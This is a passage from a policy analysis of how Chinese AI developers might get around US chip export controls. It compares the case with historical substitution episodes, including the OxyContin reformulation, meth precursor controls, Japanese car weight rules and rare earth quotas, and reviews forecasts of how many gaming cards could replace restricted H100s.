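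Guns also stay useful for much longer than AI chips. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an estimate of 400 million guns in the United States, which owners can resell. New Zealand spent $102.2 million in 2019 buying back semi-automatic and military-style guns after banning them. The US government has no practical way to buy back GPUs from China, but GPUs lose their value faster than guns. If the arithmetic speed of the best data-center GPUs keeps doubling every 1.43 years, a stockpiled chip will be about an eighth as fast as the newest one after a little over four years. Stockpiling can therefore weaken a gun ban for decades, but a control on frontier training for only a few years. Stockpiled chips stay useful for longer if the owner only wants to run models of a fixed size.

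### OxyContin and heroin

Nvidia's mining limit was meant to stop cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards without affecting gaming. Purdue Pharma tried something similar with its painkiller OxyContin in August 2010, replacing it with a version that was harder to misuse but still worked for patients. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40%, but many of the people who had misused it switched to heroin.

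*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compares US states to measure the switch from OxyContin to heroin. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a given year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. Heroin deaths had followed almost the same path in states with high and low misuse until the new version of OxyContin was introduced. From the following year, they rose more in the high-misuse states, as expected if the new version had caused the switch.

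Each one-percentage-point fall in a state's misuse rate led to about 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. The national heroin death rate rose from 1.0 per 100,000 in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014. Alpert and colleagues estimate that the new version caused up to 80% of the increase between 2010 and 2013. The new version had no net effect on total overdose deaths.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* by looking for the month when each trend changed. Consumption of oxycodone, the active ingredient in OxyContin, stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the next month. None of the seven other opioids that the US government tracks had a similar change in trend that quarter. In the short run, a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new version prevented.

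These studies are some of the best evidence that people switch when a product becomes harder to use, but they are not fully independent because both rely on US death records. Some researchers point out that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues reply that the earlier increase was too slight to explain such a sharp change in 2010. Their 80% figure is less certain because it extends a comparison between states to the whole country.

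The amount of substitution also depends on what researchers count. In a small survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment, cited by Alpert and colleagues, 33% said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70% of those, or about 23% of all the users, had moved to heroin. Yet the leakage rate measured in deaths was about 100%, partly because heroin is more dangerous. With AI chips, the difference goes the other way. If every blocked buyer of an H100 bought one RTX 5090 instead, all the buyers would have switched, but they would have replaced less than half of the computing power.

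Evans and colleagues also found that heroin deaths rose most in states where both heroin and oxycodone had been common before. Buyers switch more easily when a market for the substitute already exists. China already has workshops that refit gaming cards, vendors of smuggled chips and software for Huawei's accelerators, so a new restriction would probably cause faster switching than the 2022 restrictions did.

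The OxyContin case is a poor basis for predicting that other hardware would replace all the computing power that a control removed. A person who is dependent on opioids may feel unable to wait, but an AI company can delay a training run or train a smaller model. Heroin dealers could also increase their supply, while Huawei has too little memory to increase its supply of chips quickly.

Purdue's switch also shows the value of secrecy. The company stopped shipping the old version on August 5 without public notice and began shipping only the new one on August 9, so users had little chance to stock up. Old pills still in pharmacies made up 7.4% of OxyContin prescriptions in January 2011 and 0.6% by December. BIS had a similar reason for giving little warning of its 2022 rule. Unlike pills, which patients use up, a GPU that arrived before a rule can keep running for years.

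### Cutting off methamphetamine suppliers

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Related hospital admissions fell by 50% and treatment admissions by 35%. Use among people who had been arrested fell by 55%, but property and violent crime did not drop substantially.

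The effect didn't last. The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* reports that prices had nearly returned to their earlier level within four months, and the main health measures within about 18 months. Shostack's *It’s hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who attribute the initial success to the small number of suppliers and warn that it might be hard to repeat with drugs such as heroin and cocaine.

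One successful operation is weak evidence of how such controls usually work. In *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 laws and police operations against the chemicals used to make drugs, and judged 14 of the 37 effective and 23 ineffective. The effects lasted from a few months to seven years. The controls that failed had covered chemicals that producers didn't use, focused on small producers, or been avoided by suppliers who found other sources or routes.

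Most of the studies concern methamphetamine in the United States, and in seven of them other events could easily have affected the results. The 38% success rate is therefore not a forecast for chip controls. But the review does show that substitution doesn't always defeat a restriction quickly.

Rules on shop sales of medicines used to make methamphetamine illustrate why a control can appear to work without achieving its main purpose. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, compared states that introduced such rules at different times and estimated that the rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. But Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no evidence that a strict rule in Mississippi affected the price of methamphetamine. They think the rule probably did little to reduce use, because production could move to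 other states.

Regulators of AI chips could make the same mistake if they judged a control by how many illegal sellers it put out of business. If a smuggling network in Malaysia closed, a network in another country might take over its customers. The price of a restricted server in China would be a better measure, as long as regulators allowed for changes in demand.

The controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory are the closest match to the 1995 operation, because they also affect inputs that only a few companies make. Their effects should last longer, since new suppliers of a fairly simple chemical can appear within months, while China has spent years trying to produce advanced memory and still can't make enough. Their effects will become clearer as Huawei's stockpile of foreign memory runs out.

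### Heavier cars in Japan

Car rules offer better evidence on how makers redesign products when a rule depends on something other than the harm it is meant to reduce. Japan sets fuel-economy targets in steps, with easier targets for heavier cars. Suppose cars below 1,000 kg had to travel 16 km on a liter of fuel and all others only 15 km. The maker of a 990 kg car could then meet the rule by adding 10 kg, even though the extra weight would make the car use more fuel.

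Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for this response by counting the cars that weighed just above each step. Without the rule, the number of cars should change smoothly with weight, so a cluster just above a step indicates that makers added weight to reach it. Ito and Sallee found that makers had added an average of 110 kg to about 10% of Japanese vehicles, or about 11 kg per vehicle when averaged across all vehicles.

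An earlier version of the study (Ito and Sallee 2014) put the cost of the extra weight at roughly $1 billion a year, based on the greater danger that heavier cars pose to other people in accidents. That figure is rough, but the clusters are strong evidence that carmakers added weight to get easier targets, since there is little other reason for so many cars to weigh just enough to qualify.

The researchers also studied a subsidy that Japan introduced in 2009 for individual models that beat the fuel-economy target for their weight. A maker could qualify by improving fuel economy, adding weight or both, and its choice revealed which was cheaper. The researchers used these choices to estimate the cost of other possible rules. A single target for all cars would have cost more than the weight-based rule if every maker had to meet it alone. But if makers could sell credits to each other, it would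 have cost only half as much, according to *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018).

The exemption for gaming cards has a similar weakness, since it depends partly on how the maker markets a chip. Carmakers changed a tenth of Japan's vehicles to get an easier target, even though adding 110 kg to a car costs money and makes it worse in some ways. Calling a chip a workstation card costs much less, so it isn't surprising that the card Chinese cloud companies are ordering from Nvidia is a "workstation" card.

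Japan's fuel-economy rule led carmakers to add weight, which worked against its goal of saving fuel, whereas the TPP limit itself has made Nvidia reduce the arithmetic speed of its products for China, as BIS wanted. Nvidia did give some of those products more memory. BIS could also respond more easily than Japan's regulators, because it has to watch only a few chipmakers. But with so few products, researchers can't measure the limit's effect by counting how many cluster near the threshold, as they can with cars, and have to judge each chip separately.

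Rules that depend on a company's size can also sometimes change its behavior. Ito and Sallee cite a study that found livestock farms reduced their operations to stay below a threshold for stricter regulation. The US Clean Air Act exempts small factories in polluted areas. Another study found no evidence that companies kept their factories small to qualify, but it found that they did choose places with weaker rules. Data-center companies could respond to the November 2026 rule by keeping each site's Chinese business below the threshold or by moving that business to the United States. A check for sites just below the threshold would miss companies that had moved their Chinese business.

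### Rare earths and innovation abroad

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, catalysts, batteries and many other products. China mined 98% of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%. Over the next year or so, world prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level, depending on the metal. China removed the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

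Alfaro and colleagues measured how companies outside China responded. They rated each industry by how much of each metal it needed and how hard that metal was to replace, then compared more exposed industries with less exposed ones before and after 2010. They used a language model to identify patents that helped industries use rare earths more efficiently or do without them.

Outside China, an industry that was one standard deviation more exposed (a typical difference between industries) produced 7.4% more of these patents. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points faster each year, which adds up to about 3% over nine years. Exposed industries in China, where rare earths remained plentiful, showed no clear increase in either patents or export growth.

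Some companies stated their reasons. The Korean firm Daesung Electric, for example, patented a position sensor that needed no rare-earth magnet and mentioned the recent price rise in the patent. Growing demand for electric cars and wind turbines could also have encouraged such inventions, but the surge ended after China lifted its restrictions, even though demand for those products continued. The comparison also measures only the difference between industries, so it would miss any innovation that the shortage caused equally in all of them.

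In Alfaro and colleagues' economic model, new technology offsets the losses that the restrictions would otherwise have caused abroad. This result depends on assumptions, such as how quickly inventors can switch between problems, much more than the patent counts do.

The study supports the idea that Chinese AI developers will find ways to do more with fewer chips. There too, a dominant foreign supplier restricted an input that was hard to replace, and skilled engineers elsewhere had a strong reason to use less of it. But most products contain so little rare earth that a manufacturer could often pay ten times the price while its engineers looked for an alternative. Computing power, by contrast, is one of an AI developer's largest costs.

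The benefits may also spread differently. Chinese manufacturers had little reason to save a metal they could easily get, and productivity in China grew more slowly in exposed industries than in others. But US AI developers also benefit from the efficient methods that Chinese developers publish, so the chip shortage could lead to a lot of innovation in China without helping it catch up.

### A case of small substitution

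Buyers had much less success finding other suppliers of rare earths than using less of them. Alfaro and colleagues describe the growth of new supply as slow and limited, even with prices at least ten times as high. A processing plant in Malaysia began production in 2013, but the government had approved it in 2007, long before the shortage. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened in 2015, soon closed when its owner went bankrupt, and started again only in 2018.

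Other sources did little to fill the gap. Companies with stockpiles were afraid to sell them in case they couldn't buy more, and recycling didn't pay because most products contain so little rare earth material. China's share of mining has since fallen from 98% to about 60%, but it still does about 90% of the processing, so it could still threaten another shortage fifteen years after the first. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earth exports to every country, some of which also apply to products made elsewhere, according to the Institute for Progress.

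Rare earths are evidence that even a high price does not always bring in another supplier. New mines and processing plants take years to build, and processing is difficult and often toxic. Making advanced chips is at least as hard to learn. China can design accelerators but still has trouble manufacturing them, much as other countries can mine rare earths but have trouble processing them. This suggests that for several more years, Chinese chips will replace only a small share of the computing power lost to the controls.

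There are two reasons to expect China to do better with chips than other countries did with rare earths. The Chinese government is putting far more effort into replacing US chips than most governments put into rare earths after 2010. Chinese companies also have partial substitutes, including gaming cards and weaker data-center chips, while some uses of rare earths had no substitute.

The bankruptcy at Mountain Pass suggests that anyone who builds a replacement also risks losing customers if the original supply returns. Rare earth prices had been falling since 2011, and China lifted its quotas in the year the mine reopened, which probably made it much harder for a more expensive producer to survive. Huawei could face the same problem if Washington allowed large sales of better Nvidia chips. Beijing protects Huawei from that competition by limiting imports of the H200, but Chinese AI developers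 have less computing power in the meantime.

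## Forecasts and simulations of substitution

Earlier restrictions suggest how buyers might react to new ones, and forecasters try to estimate the size of that reaction. Some researchers simulate a buyer with a given budget, others add up the sources of supply, and forecasting sites collect predictions from many people. So far, U.S. and Chinese government decisions have upset these forecasts more than anything about the hardware has.

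### The IAPS simulation

The IAPS study of gaming cards includes a simulation to 2035 in which a well-funded Chinese buyer collects as many high-end gaming cards as it can for use in data centers. The three scenarios differ mainly in how much the buyer spends and how much of the market it can reach. IAPS probably finished the simulation in 2024, since the study describes GPT-5 as OpenAI's next major model.

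| Scenario | How the buyer gets cards | How plausible IAPS considered it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept small enough not to provoke stricter rules | Likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly worked and policy on gaming cards changed little |
| Massive investment | Legal imports on a much larger scale | Implausible, but useful as an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, plus smuggling | No probability given |

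The simulated buyer could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut that number to about a third. IAPS assumed that a high-end gaming card would cost less than a tenth as much as a data-center GPU, and estimated that data-center GPUs' lead in training speed would grow from threefold to fivefold. The stockpile would supply at most about a fifth as much computing power as IAPS expected from Chinese-made chips.

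Chinese companies seem to have bought cards faster than that. The Financial Times put their purchases of gaming and workstation GPUs for AI at more than a million in one year, though the buyers were many companies rather than one stockpiler.

IAPS considered massive investment implausible because BIS would probably respond to imports on that scale. By October 2026, however, Chinese customers had ordered more than six million RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards, which were still legal to export. Nvidia's production was the tighter limit. A source quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) said the company could make at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027. IAPS also had no scenario in which Beijing kept cards out, as it apparently did with the RTX 5090D V2 in May 2026.

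The estimate of a fifth has held up better, at least for training. A million cards with a TPP just under 4,800 are equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, or a third of Huawei's expected output for 2026. If they are all gaming cards, Nvidia's half-speed limit reduces their peak training speed to that of about 150,000 H100s, or 17% of Huawei's output. Counting other Chinese chipmakers would lower both shares.

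IAPS was also right that demand for gaming cards in data centers would depend on China's supply of accelerators. It expected Chinese companies to have little reason to use the cards there beyond the short term if China could make plenty of good accelerators. Huawei's memory shortage has prevented that, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain behind Nvidia for the rest of the decade. Huawei mainly plans to improve its chips by stacking layers of circuits. Its first stacked accelerator is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first stacked chip, which will also use a more advanced manufacturing process.

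The simulation is better evidence of how many cards a buyer could collect than of what the buyer could do with them. IAPS thought the stockpile could quickly replicate GPT-4. Running at 30% of peak speed, 300,000 RTX 5090s would take about six days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly the number used to train GPT-4. But Puro-2B was trained on only 96 gaming cards, and nobody has published a test of anything close to 300,000.

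### A forecast of China's purchases in 2026

Erich Grunewald, who helped make the first estimate of chip smuggling, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Legal imports of H200s would account for about 60% and Huawei's chips for about 25%. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips that foreign factories had made illegally for Chinese proxies.

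At 2.5 H100-equivalents per B300, the forecast comes to about 800,000. The table compares it with estimates of what happened.

| Source | Forecast, H100-equivalents | Estimate for 2026, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 480,000 | 30,000 to 100,000 |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 880,000 (Epoch AI) or 155,000 to 400,000 (Institute for Progress) |
| Smuggling and illegal production | 120,000 | about 330,000 |
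| Total | 800,000 (375,000 to 1.5 million) | 500,000 to 1.3 million |

The H200 forecast was reasonable when Grunewald made it. Washington had just relaxed its rules, and the headline of Liu's *China Approves First Batch of Nvidia H200 AI Chip Imports* suggested that Beijing would let the chips in. But none had arrived by May 27, according to Octagon AI (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 each. If "several" means three to all ten of the companies that Washington approved, 30,000 to 100,000 H200s have reached the mainland, which is 6% to 21% of the forecast. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's sales guidance for the next quarter includes no licensed Hopper chips, so the last weeks of the year are unlikely to change the total much.

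The estimates for Huawei differ too much to settle whether Grunewald was right about its production. His figure of 200,000 is within the Institute for Progress's range but less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. The smuggling figure in the table assumes smuggling continued at the average pace implied by Epoch AI's median for 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis's more recent work suggests smuggling may have sped up.

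The total is probably within Grunewald's range, but partly by luck. Without the H200s, his forecast would have been 320,000 H100-equivalents, below that range. If he underestimated smuggling and possibly Huawei's production, those errors offset much of the H200 shortfall. A better forecast would have given separate annual totals with and without Beijing letting in large numbers of H200s.

The result also depends on whether the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong count as acquired. If they do, they would more than fill the gap in legal imports, and with Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei they would bring the total to about 1.9 million, well above the range. But mainland companies can't use them until Beijing lets them in. AsiaOne cites a July report that total approvals might be fewer than 200,000 chips.

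Grunewald's breakdown had no category for gaming and workstation cards, which may have added up to 300,000 H100-equivalents. He left out rented chips because the customer doesn't own them, but he noted that a single cluster shared by ByteDance and Oracle might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer, almost four fifths of everything he expected China to acquire.

### Questions on forecasting sites

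Questions on forecasting sites have deadlines, so their answers should be easier to score. In Metaculus' *Will controlled AI chips be smuggled into China* (2024), users estimated the chance that smugglers would bring chips through each of twelve countries before 2026. At one point they gave Singapore 89%, Vietnam 85%, Malaysia 56% and Indonesia 20%. It made sense to rank Singapore highest, given the cases that have come to light there, but Malaysia's estimate should have been much higher, given the gap in its trade records with China.

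About 1,800 people took part in the Metaculus question *Will any NVIDIA GPUs better than the H200 be allowed*, which covered exports to China before March 14, 2026, and resolved to no. One argument for yes was Jensen Huang's remark in August 2025 that selling a Blackwell chip to China was "a real possibility".

Some questions turn out to be hard to score. Metaculus annulled one by Lawrence (2023), on exports of controlled chips to China, two years after it opened. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page, the consensus probability that the United States would introduce new or expanded controls on AI chips, cloud access or model parameters in 2025 fell from 55% in May to 10% in December. Yet Washington had restricted the H20 in April 2025. The question may have excluded measures taken before it opened, or letters sent to individual companies, but either way the 10%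 is a poor guide to how much the rules changed that year.

Yes-or-no questions also give little information about quantity. The prediction market Kalshi took bets on whether H200s would reach China before 2027, as listed in ClearMarket's *Will Nvidia H200 chips be delivered to China before 2027?* (2026). The recent deliveries should make the answer yes, but 30,000 chips would produce the same answer as Grunewald's 480,000.

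None of these questions measures substitution directly. A more useful question is how much more a high-end gaming card will cost in Shenzhen than in the United States six months after a new rule. Shop prices could settle it, and the answer would help separate the effect of the rule from that of worldwide demand.

### Replacing 100,000 H100s for training

Suppose a new rule stopped Chinese developers from getting 100,000 H100s that they wanted for large training runs. The number of gaming cards needed to replace them depends on the assumed difference in speed:

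| Assumption | Cards needed |
|---|---|
| IAPS's threefold gap | 300,000 |
| Peak training speed of an RTX 5090 | 470,000 |
| The same, with a fifth of that speed lost to slow links | 590,000 |
| Peak training speed of an RTX 5090D | 660,000 |

Nvidia does not publish how many high-end cards it sells, but its gaming revenue allows a rough estimate. Revenue of $4.3 billion in the quarter ending in October 2025 implies about $17 billion a year. If cards like the RTX 5090 made up 10% to 25% of that and sold for $2,000 each, Nvidia sold 860,000 to 2.1 million a year. Replacing the H100s with 470,000 cards would take between a fifth and a little over half of a year's sales.

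Nvidia may struggle to make more cards. The 470,000 cards would need about 15 million GB of memory, nearly twice as much as the 100,000 H100s. The RTX Pro 5500 uses GDDR7 graphics memory, according to HardverFokusz, and so does the RTX 5090. If that memory is scarce, making more of one card leaves less for the other. Three million RTX Pro 5500s would need as much as nearly eight million RTX 5090s, so a forecast can't add full production of one to full production of the other. Two sources cited by Stan also expect Nvidia to use much of its TSMC manufacturing capacity for Rubin, its next data-center platform, from 2027.

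If production can't grow, Chinese AI companies have to outbid gamers and other buyers. Suppose Nvidia makes 1.5 million high-end cards a year and AI companies take 470,000 that would otherwise have gone to other buyers, who must then make do with 31% fewer. The price rise depends on those buyers' own-price elasticity:

| Other buyers' own-price elasticity | Price rise |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112% |
| 1 | 46% |
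| 2 | 21% |

These elasticities are guesses, but the middle result is close to what happened in the United States in late 2023. PC Gamer found most of the remaining RTX 4090s selling for $2,249 or more, at least 41% above list price. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 4090 cards reportedly hoarded for sale to China*, high-end cards had sold at or slightly below list price for the previous year, so the new US rule probably caused much of the jump.

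Higher prices also make gaming cards a less attractive substitute. IAPS estimated that these cards offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar as data-center GPUs. Some RTX 5090s cost $8,500 in October 2026. At that price, the cards needed to match one H100's training speed would cost about $40,000, more than the H100's release price of $34,000.

The comparison is different in China, where restricted chips have become expensive too. An H200 server there costs about $110,000 per chip, and AsiaOne reports that Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan (about $2.9 million). RTX 5090s are listed illegally in China for $13,500 each. Even at that price, enough of them to match an H200's training speed would cost about $63,000. The cards would also need servers and more electricity, but the trade could still be profitable.

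Chinese AI companies might obtain between 200,000 and a million suitable cards in a year. The low figure applies if Beijing keeps gaming cards out and Nvidia fills only 5% to 10% of the RTX Pro 5500 orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Even that figure may be too high for the first few months, since Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) reports that Chinese companies expect only tens of thousands of the cards by early 2027. The high figure is roughly the number that Chinese AI companies reportedly bought in the past year.

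At the RTX 5090's peak training speed, 500,000 cards could replace about 106,000 H100s. The estimate ranges from 30,000 H100s, assuming the fewest and slowest cards, to 330,000, assuming the most cards and IAPS's threefold gap between the H100 and the card. The cards could therefore replace all 100,000 H100s in theory, but this would require a year of good supply and a cluster thousands of times larger than the one that trained Puro-2B.

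Even that probably overstates the effect of a new rule. If Chinese companies would have bought 400,000 of the 500,000 cards anyway, the rule would lead them to replace only about 21,000 H100s.

### Replacing them for running models

Running models takes fewer cards than training them, because memory matters more than arithmetic speed. About 190,000 RTX 5090s match the memory bandwidth of 100,000 H100s. Matching their memory capacity takes 250,000 RTX 5090s, or about 330,000 of the RTX 5090D V2, which has only 24 GB. The number needed in practice depends on the size of the model and how many people use it at once.

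| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards obtained in a year | 200,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
| Cards per H100, training | 6.6 | 4.7 | 3 |
| H100s replaced, training | 30,000 | 106,000 | 330,000 |
| Cards per H100, running models | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| H100s replaced, running models | 60,000 | 200,000 | 530,000 |

A card can't do both jobs at once, so the two results are alternatives. The extremes are unlikely, since each combines the best or worst supply with the best or worst performance.

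The RTX Pro 5500, with its larger memory, could do better than the table suggests. If memory size were the only limit, 200,000 of them would replace 200,000 H100s. But if the work involved reading long documents, arithmetic speed would matter more, and it would take at least 3.3 cards to replace one H100.

A test by io.net, a company that rents out scattered GPUs, also suggests that gaming cards can do this work well. Peck's *Study finds consumer GPUs can cut AI inference costs* reports that io.net's clusters of RTX 4090s delivered 62% to 78% of the throughput of H100 hardware at about half the cost. The company benefits from such a result, and a comparison between clusters doesn't show how many cards replace one H100. An RTX 4090 has less than a third of an H100's memory speed, so the gaming clusters may have contained more cards.

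These amounts are small compared with what the controls may have removed. If China was about 3.2 million H100-equivalents short at the end of 2025, as in the earlier smuggling calculation, a year's worth of cards would fill about 3% of the shortfall for training (range 1% to 10%) and about 6% for running models (range 2% to 17%). Several years of purchases would add up to more, but the shortfall would probably grow as well.

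### Adjusting for historical cases

The historical cases can correct assumptions that this arithmetic leaves out, such as how soon buyers switch.

| Feature | Most useful cases | Adjustment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory buying | Huawei's memory purchases, RTX 4090s in 2023, assault weapons | Move about three months of purchases to before an expected rule on cards | High for chips, low for guns |
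| Speed of substitution | Bitcoin miners, OxyContin, rare earths | Months for gaming cards, years for Chinese accelerators | Moderate |
| Persistence | Bitcoin mining in China, methamphetamine, assault weapons | Little decline for running models, a fast one for frontier training | Moderate for mining, low for the others |
| Supply limits | Rare earths, Huawei's memory shortage, encryption | Keep the upper limit of a million cards a year | High for the first two, almost none for encryption |

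Chinese companies can react to a leak well before a rule appears. *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), notes that plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months early, which let Huawei stockpile a year's worth. Buyers of gaming cards would face more competition from other customers, so three months' worth seems a safer guess. In the middle case, that would move 125,000 cards from the year after the rule to the year before it. Buyers would then get 625,000 cards in the year before the rule, enough to replace 133,000 H100s for training, and at most 375,000 in the year after, enough to replace 80,000.

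The assault weapons ban would suggest a much larger surge, but it deserves little weight because Nvidia can't expand production as quickly as gun makers did. The hoarding of RTX 4090s is more relevant, but traders did most of it, so it is better evidence about prices than about how much AI companies can use.

The cases differ most in how quickly substitution happened. Heroin deaths began to rise within a month of OxyContin's reformulation, and Bitcoin mining recovered worldwide in about half a year, while new suppliers of rare earths took many years to emerge. The speed depended mostly on whether the substitute already existed. Gaming cards already exist, so most of the switch to them could happen within a year, while extra production by Huawei would take longer.

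Methamphetamine prices returned to normal within months of a successful crackdown, whereas much of China's Bitcoin mining continued for years after the government banned it. Bitcoin mining is the better guide to how chip controls would affect running AI models. Frontier training is different because a stockpile would lose 77% of its speed relative to the newest chips within three years if the best chips keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years.

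Of the cases outside computing, rare earths are the best evidence about supply. Encryption software should get almost no weight on that question because producing it doesn't require a factory. The OxyContin studies are strong evidence that a restriction can cause substitution, but not strong evidence of how much substitution to expect with chips.

Forecasts can also be wrong when they rely on a case that seems more similar. CNAS (2023) noted that about $570 million worth of US chips had reached Russia from Hong Kong and mainland China in 2022 despite sanctions. At the prices in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, that amount would buy only 23,000 to 32,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China averages about 330,000 a year, at least ten times as many. Russia needed many kinds of chips and had no AI industry comparable to China's, so a forecast based on its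 purchases would have missed most of China's demand for smuggled AI chips.
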